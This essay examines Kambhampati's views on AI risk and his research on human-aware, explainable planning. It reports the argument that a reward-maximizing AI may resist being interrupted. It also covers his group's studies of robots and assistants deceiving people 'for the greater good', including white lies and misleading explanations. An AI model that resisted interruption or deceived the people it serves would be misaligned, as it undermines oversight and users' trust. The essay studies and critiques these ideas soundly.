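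In its response to the White House, which MIRI excerpted, Bostrom's institute at Oxford set out parts of the technical argument for working on the problem early. A system that learns to maximize a reward may have an incentive to stop people from interrupting it, because an interruption would cost it future reward. It may also take its objective too literally and do something destructive that technically counts as success. The argument does not require machines to hate people or become conscious. Andrew Critch of MIRI added that machine learning had advanced quickly because researchers could build something and see what happened, but he thought this would be a reckless way to develop a superintelligent machine. They would need a theory of how it would behave before they turned it on.

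If Critch was right, a forecast of fifty years was no reason to delay the work, because nobody knew how long the theory would take. Kambhampati's concession allowed for some of this research. He and Russell may have disagreed more about how many people should do it, and how much the public needed to hear about it, than about whether anyone should do it at all.

His own position was strong because people were already living with the other problems. On the podcast he supported European rules that would require companies to explain automated decisions, and praised ProPublica's reporting on bias in software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. He pointed out that a system trained on pictures of today's professors might learn that professors are white men. He also had reason to be annoyed with the press, which had just spread a false story that Facebook had shut down chatbots for inventing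 a secret language.

That story is good evidence of bad reporting, but it does not show that fear of superintelligence was keeping governments from dealing with bias or unemployment. The White House report is a counterexample, because it considered superintelligence and still put present problems first.

### How his predictions look now

Kambhampati gave no date or number for the decline of radiology, so his forecast is hard to assess. Hospitals still need radiologists in 2026. On the podcast he advised mothers not to let their children grow up to be radiologists. It is too early to judge that advice, because a child who was ten in 2017 would now be about nineteen and many years from qualifying.

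His reasoning had a weakness, though. In June 2017 he said that machines were already better at reading X-rays, but on the podcast he limited this to "multiple narrow tasks". He also told Reese that jobs requiring several different abilities in a day's work, such as caring for the sick and elderly, were harder to automate. By that test radiologists were safer than he thought, because they also advise other doctors and carry out some procedures themselves.

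Superintelligence has become much more central to the discussion. As late as March 2025, an AFP story in Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers regarded talk of imminent human-level AI as marketing. AAAI published a report on the future of AI research that same month, and Brookings mentions it in discussing the many researchers who doubted that the methods behind language models would lead to general intelligence. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "breathtaking leaps" within a year in autonomy, hacking and the ability to speed up AI research. Faster AI research is the first step in the intelligence explosion that the White House report had treated as speculation ten years earlier.

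Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, joined its board that month. He wrote that he expected people to permanently lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and that most people could then die. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. There is still no agreement about the danger. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, who sat with Kambhampati on the Partnership's first board, considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Journalists chose which individuals to quote, so these views cannot replace a survey.

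The fifty to seventy-five years that AAAI's fellows expected have not passed, so nobody can yet say that their median was wrong. But "far-fetched" looks like a worse description of the risk now that a member of OpenAI's board treats it as a practical problem. Kambhampati's claim that AI's effects on work and fairness needed attention first is easier to defend, because it could have been true in 2017 even if superintelligence comes much sooner than he expected.

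On 27 February 2025, AAAI honored people on both sides of the argument. It gave Kambhampati its Patrick Henry Winston Outstanding Educator Award, partly for his teaching and partly for "broad and sustained engagement with the public on AI and its societal impact", according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2025 award winners* (2025). At the same ceremony, AAAI gave Russell its award for AI that benefits humanity, crediting him with "leadership in creating the field of AI safety".

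## What did his presidential address ask of AI researchers, and what ethical problems did it raise?

Kambhampati gave his presidential address to AAAI in New Orleans in February 2018, and AI Magazine published a written version in 2020. The summer before the address, he had told reporters that fear of a robot takeover was a distraction. In the address, he told his colleagues that they were partly to blame for the public's fears because of the kind of AI they had chosen to build.

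Kambhampati began with a slide of statements about AI. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng had called it the new electricity, Google's Sundar Pichai had ranked it above both fire and electricity, and the physicist Stephen Hawking had said it could be the worst event in the history of civilization. Kambhampati complained that AI's famous successes had come either far from people, like the rovers on Mars, or in competition with them, like the programs that beat champions at chess, Go and poker. Few researchers had worked on machines that cooperate with people, and he was not surprised that many laypeople were afraid.

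Kambhampati argued that researchers had a "responsibility to design agents that can and will get along with us". He had already promoted this human-aware AI at IJCAI 2016, where the theme's tagline was a question about why anyone would "intentionally design a dystopian future and spend time being paranoid about it".

He explained public fear only in passing and cited no survey to support his explanation. One of his own examples counts against it. He mentioned HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to show that people have long imagined AI as a companion. But HAL kills most of the crew even though it converses easily with them and understands them well, so a machine that understands people is not necessarily less frightening than one that ignores them.

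### Why researchers had kept people out

Kambhampati said part of the reluctance came from a worry about cheating. If a person helps an AI system, the person may be doing the intelligent part, as in the original Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing "automaton" with a man hidden inside. Some early planning programs did rely on people to steer their search for a solution.

He replied that cooperation is a large part of intelligence. He cited evolutionary theories that human brains developed more to deal with other people than to escape from lions. He also cited the Sally-Anne test, which checks whether a child understands that someone else can hold a false belief.

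His slides included more direct evidence from experiments with Nancy Cooke, an expert on human teamwork. Fifty pairs of people carried out a simulated search and rescue task in Minecraft, with one person in each pair playing the robot. Teams did worse when the experimenters restricted the "robot's" language. The human operators also felt a heavier workload when the "robot" did not know what difficulties they faced. These results are a good guide to what a robot teammate should be able to do, but they are not evidence that a machine could do it, because a person played the robot.

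### What the system needs to know

An ordinary planning program has a model of its own task: its goal, the actions it can take, and what each action requires and changes. Kambhampati wanted a robot to also estimate the person's goals and abilities, so that it could offer help or keep out of the way. He also wanted it to estimate what the person believes about it, so that it could anticipate when its behavior would look strange.

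He illustrated this with a robot searching a damaged building for injured people while a human commander directs it from outside. Both start with the same map. The robot then finds that rubble blocks the shortest route, which the commander still expects it to take.

The robot could clear the rubble and go the expected way, which Kambhampati calls explicable behavior. An explicable plan has to work in the robot's own model and be nearly as good as the best plan in the person's model. Or the robot could take the route that is now the shortest and tell the commander about the rubble. This is model reconciliation, in which the robot corrects the person's model until its plan is the best one in that model too.

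Clearing rubble takes effort, and explanations take up the commander's time. A robot can also combine the two approaches by choosing a plan somewhat closer to what the person expects and explaining the rest. In his slides, Kambhampati expressed the choice as minimizing

|E| + α × (C(π) − C*)

|E| is the number of corrections in the explanation, C(π) is the cost of the chosen plan to the robot, C* is the cost of its best plan, and α sets how much the extra cost counts relative to each correction. The chosen plan must be the best one in the person's corrected model. Suppose clearing the rubble costs ten units more than the detour, and one correction is enough to explain the detour. Clearing the rubble then scores 10α, and taking the detour with an explanation scores 1, so the robot should take the detour and explain it whenever α is above 0.1.

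### The robot that tucks its arm

The address also used an example from *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017). Fetch, a one-armed wheeled robot, has to carry a block from one place to another. Its best plan is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move, and put the block down, but the person watching sees no reason for it to tuck its arm.

The person doesn't know that Fetch must have its arm tucked and its torso lowered before it moves, or that tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. Fetch could topple over if it moved without doing this.

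| What the robot explains | How the plan looks to the person |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Tucking the arm is a wasted step |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | The plan is the best available, but later news could change that |
| Moving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm lowers it | The plan is as good as any, whatever else the person learns |
| All three facts | The person's model now matches the robot's |

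One correction is enough at first, but the plan can look wrong again if the person later reads in the manual that Fetch must lower its torso before moving. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, so she concludes that the robot has left out a step.

The two corrections in the third row prevent this. If every action costs the same, the person may think Fetch could just as well lower its torso without tucking its arm, so the robot's plan ties for best. If she then learns that the arm must be tucked as well, she can rule out that alternative, and the robot's plan is still the best. Telling her that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking the arm lowers the torso would also work. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, note that there may be more than one shortest explanation of either kind.

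To find the shortest explanation, a program starts from the person's model and changes one fact at a time until the robot's plan is the best one in that model. To find an explanation that will last, it starts from the robot's model and looks for the largest set of differences it can safely leave unexplained. With Fetch, this means the person has one fewer fact to hear. With a robot that has hundreds of actions, the reduction could be much greater.

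Kambhampati reported some evidence that people find these explanations natural. In experiments, people gave each other explanations of this type and needed fewer of them when the behavior was explicable.

For this method, Chakraborti and colleagues made the strong assumptions that the robot already has the person's model, written in the same formal language as its own, and that the person can work out the best plan as well as a computer can. In his address, Kambhampati described ways to learn the person's model or cope with an incomplete one, which relaxes the first assumption but not the second.

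The corrections also go only from the robot to the person, which is dangerous if the robot is wrong about the rubble because its sensors are faulty. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (2022) proposed a broader framework, partly because the original was designed for settings where the person is a passive observer, even though the research program was about teamwork.

### From explaining to lying

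In model reconciliation, every correction has to agree with the robot's own model, so the robot tells the person only what is true according to that model. If a programmer removes that restriction, the same search can produce whatever belief makes the plan look best, even if it is false.

Kambhampati himself raised the problem of machines deceiving people. He said a personal assistant with a good model of its user could tell white lies to get the user to eat healthily. His slides also mentioned negotiating software that misrepresents its intentions for material gain. He thought people were especially easy to fool when a machine seemed social. Nobody who saw Shakey, an early mobile robot, assumed it could play basketball, but the first people to use ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, confided in it.

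Sreedharan and colleagues admit that a minimal explanation can be a lie by omission, because it may depend on the person's remaining false beliefs. The single correction about Fetch's arm, for example, works only if the person doesn't know about the torso. They also note that telling the truth may be easier for a computer than lying, because there are many more false statements to search through. But this is a weak safeguard, since a lie can be shorter than the truth, and short messages are useful in an emergency.

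In *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018) distinguished this from the value alignment problem, in which a system's goal is badly specified or misunderstood. A robot could share its team's goal exactly and still lie because the lie helps to achieve it. Since people value honesty as well as results, a goal that leaves honesty out is arguably badly specified too, but somebody would still have to decide how much honesty is worth when lives are at stake.

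### Would people accept it?

To find out, Chakraborti and Kambhampati recruited 147 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid them a dollar each. The participants imagined two teammates searching one floor of a building after an earthquake. For 49 participants, both teammates were human. Another 50 judged a robot's behavior toward a human teammate, and the other 48 imagined that their own teammate was a robot.

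All participants considered three kinds of deception. In one, a searcher falsely reports that an area has already been explored, to send the teammate elsewhere. In another, the teammate asks about a roundabout route, and the searcher falsely says that one particular door is blocked, which is quicker than listing all the rubble. In the third, the searcher has no key to a door and secretly blocks the teammate's path so that the teammate has to come and open it. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each deception was fine, then rated it again assuming the teammate would probably find out.

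People split into two camps over the false report, and neither the type of teammate nor the risk of discovery made much difference. They were more tolerant of the white lie about the door. About 60% approved of telling it to a robot, and that group stayed positive even if the robot would find out, while approval in the other groups disappeared. About 60% also approved of blocking a robot's path, but people were ambivalent about blocking a human's.

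Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) concluded in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* that the public seemed to view lying for the greater good positively, especially if the teammate would not find out. ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* (2019) recast this as a positive view of AI lying for the greater good.

The results don't support that version very well. Participants approved most clearly of people deceiving robots, which is nearly the reverse of the ethical problem. Their overall answers about robots deceiving people were almost identical to those about people deceiving each other, with strong support and strong opposition. The questions also stated that the deception improved the team's performance or explained the plan more effectively, which a real robot could not always know. The scenarios took the deceiver's point of view, and people might have answered differently if they had imagined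 learning afterward that a robot had lied to them.

The 2019 paper is more cautious when it compares robots with doctors, who have a long history of keeping the truth from patients. Chakraborti and Kambhampati called their own position on deception "similarly patronizing". They noted that both doctors and patients have become less supportive of withholding information, and asked what a patient who does not know the whole truth is consenting to. They also discussed the philosopher Sissela Bok's idea of cumulative harm. A placebo depends on trust in the doctor, and that trust declines as people learn that doctors deceive them. An assistant that lies about food every day would have the same problem, and unlike the rescue robot, it could rarely justify its lies by an emergency.

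They did not propose a rule for when a machine may lie. They ended the paper by asking researchers to reflect on their work and acknowledging that all the deceptions were slight modifications of algorithms Chakraborti had developed with good intentions as a graduate student. In their later book, Sreedharan and colleagues ask designers to build AI that understands people's values and beliefs without exploiting them "with intent to cause harm". That would rule out a swindler's negotiating software, but not the assistant that lies about food, because its designers mean well.

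### Does the idea hold up?

The call for cooperative machines predated Kambhampati's 2018 address. He acknowledged that he was following Barbara Grosz, whose presidential address had been about collaborative systems. Stefik (2024), in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs*, traces the idea through several AAAI presidents, beginning with Daniel Bobrow's address in 1990, though he misdates Kambhampati's to 2016. In April 2024, Stefik thought robust AI systems able to collaborate like talented people were still out of reach.

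Freedman (2022) raises a more specific objection in *AI-HRI Brings New Dimensions to Human-Aware Design for Human-Aware AI*. He points out that the IJCAI track, the address and the published article gave motivations and examples for human-aware AI but no formal definition. This left it unclear whether a system could become human-aware just by learning patterns from data about people.

Freedman shows how hard it is to test whether a system is human-aware. If the test required the system to respond differently to different people in otherwise identical situations, a random number generator would often pass, while a system that thought carefully about each person and always refused to harm anyone would fail.

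The objection is fair, but it applies to some of the work more than the rest. Kambhampati's group gave exact definitions of explicable plans and of explanations, and anyone can check whether a program meets them. But there is no test for whether a whole system is human-aware, or more so than another. Researchers can manage without one for a while, but customers cannot tell what an assistant advertised as human-aware is supposed to do.

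The method may also carry over only partly to language models. Fetch's model is a short list of actions, each with its requirements and effects, so a program can compare it with the person's model fact by fact. A language model has no such list. Kambhampati said in 2018 that he believed his frameworks could readily be adapted to other kinds of models. One way, described by Sreedharan and colleagues, is to build a simplified model of a program's behavior in terms the user understands. But they concede that the resulting explanations could be called a form of lying, since the program never used the simplified model to make its decision. The advice to start from what the listener believes still applies to language models, but it is much harder to guarantee that every correction is true of the system's actual decision-making.

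Kambhampati's recent work suggests that users should not rely on a language model's written reasoning to explain its answers. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on mazes and a standard search program's step-by-step records, so every step could be checked. Valid steps and correct solutions were only loosely related, and models trained on records swapped between different mazes could do as well as or better than those trained on the correct records. These were special-purpose models, so the result may not apply fully to commercial ones, but studies with users also give reasons for caution. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), DeepSeek R1's reasoning text was the most useful for training other models and the hardest for people to interpret.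 In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), 43.6% of the answers that people accepted after reading a summary of the model's reasoning were wrong, and the rate was lowest when they saw arguments both for and against the answer. A language model can evidently give people false beliefs without the deliberate modeling of their minds that worried Kambhampati in 2018. In that year's address he called comprehensible explanations critical for trust, but he and his colleagues now argue that trust in an answer should come from checking the answer itself.
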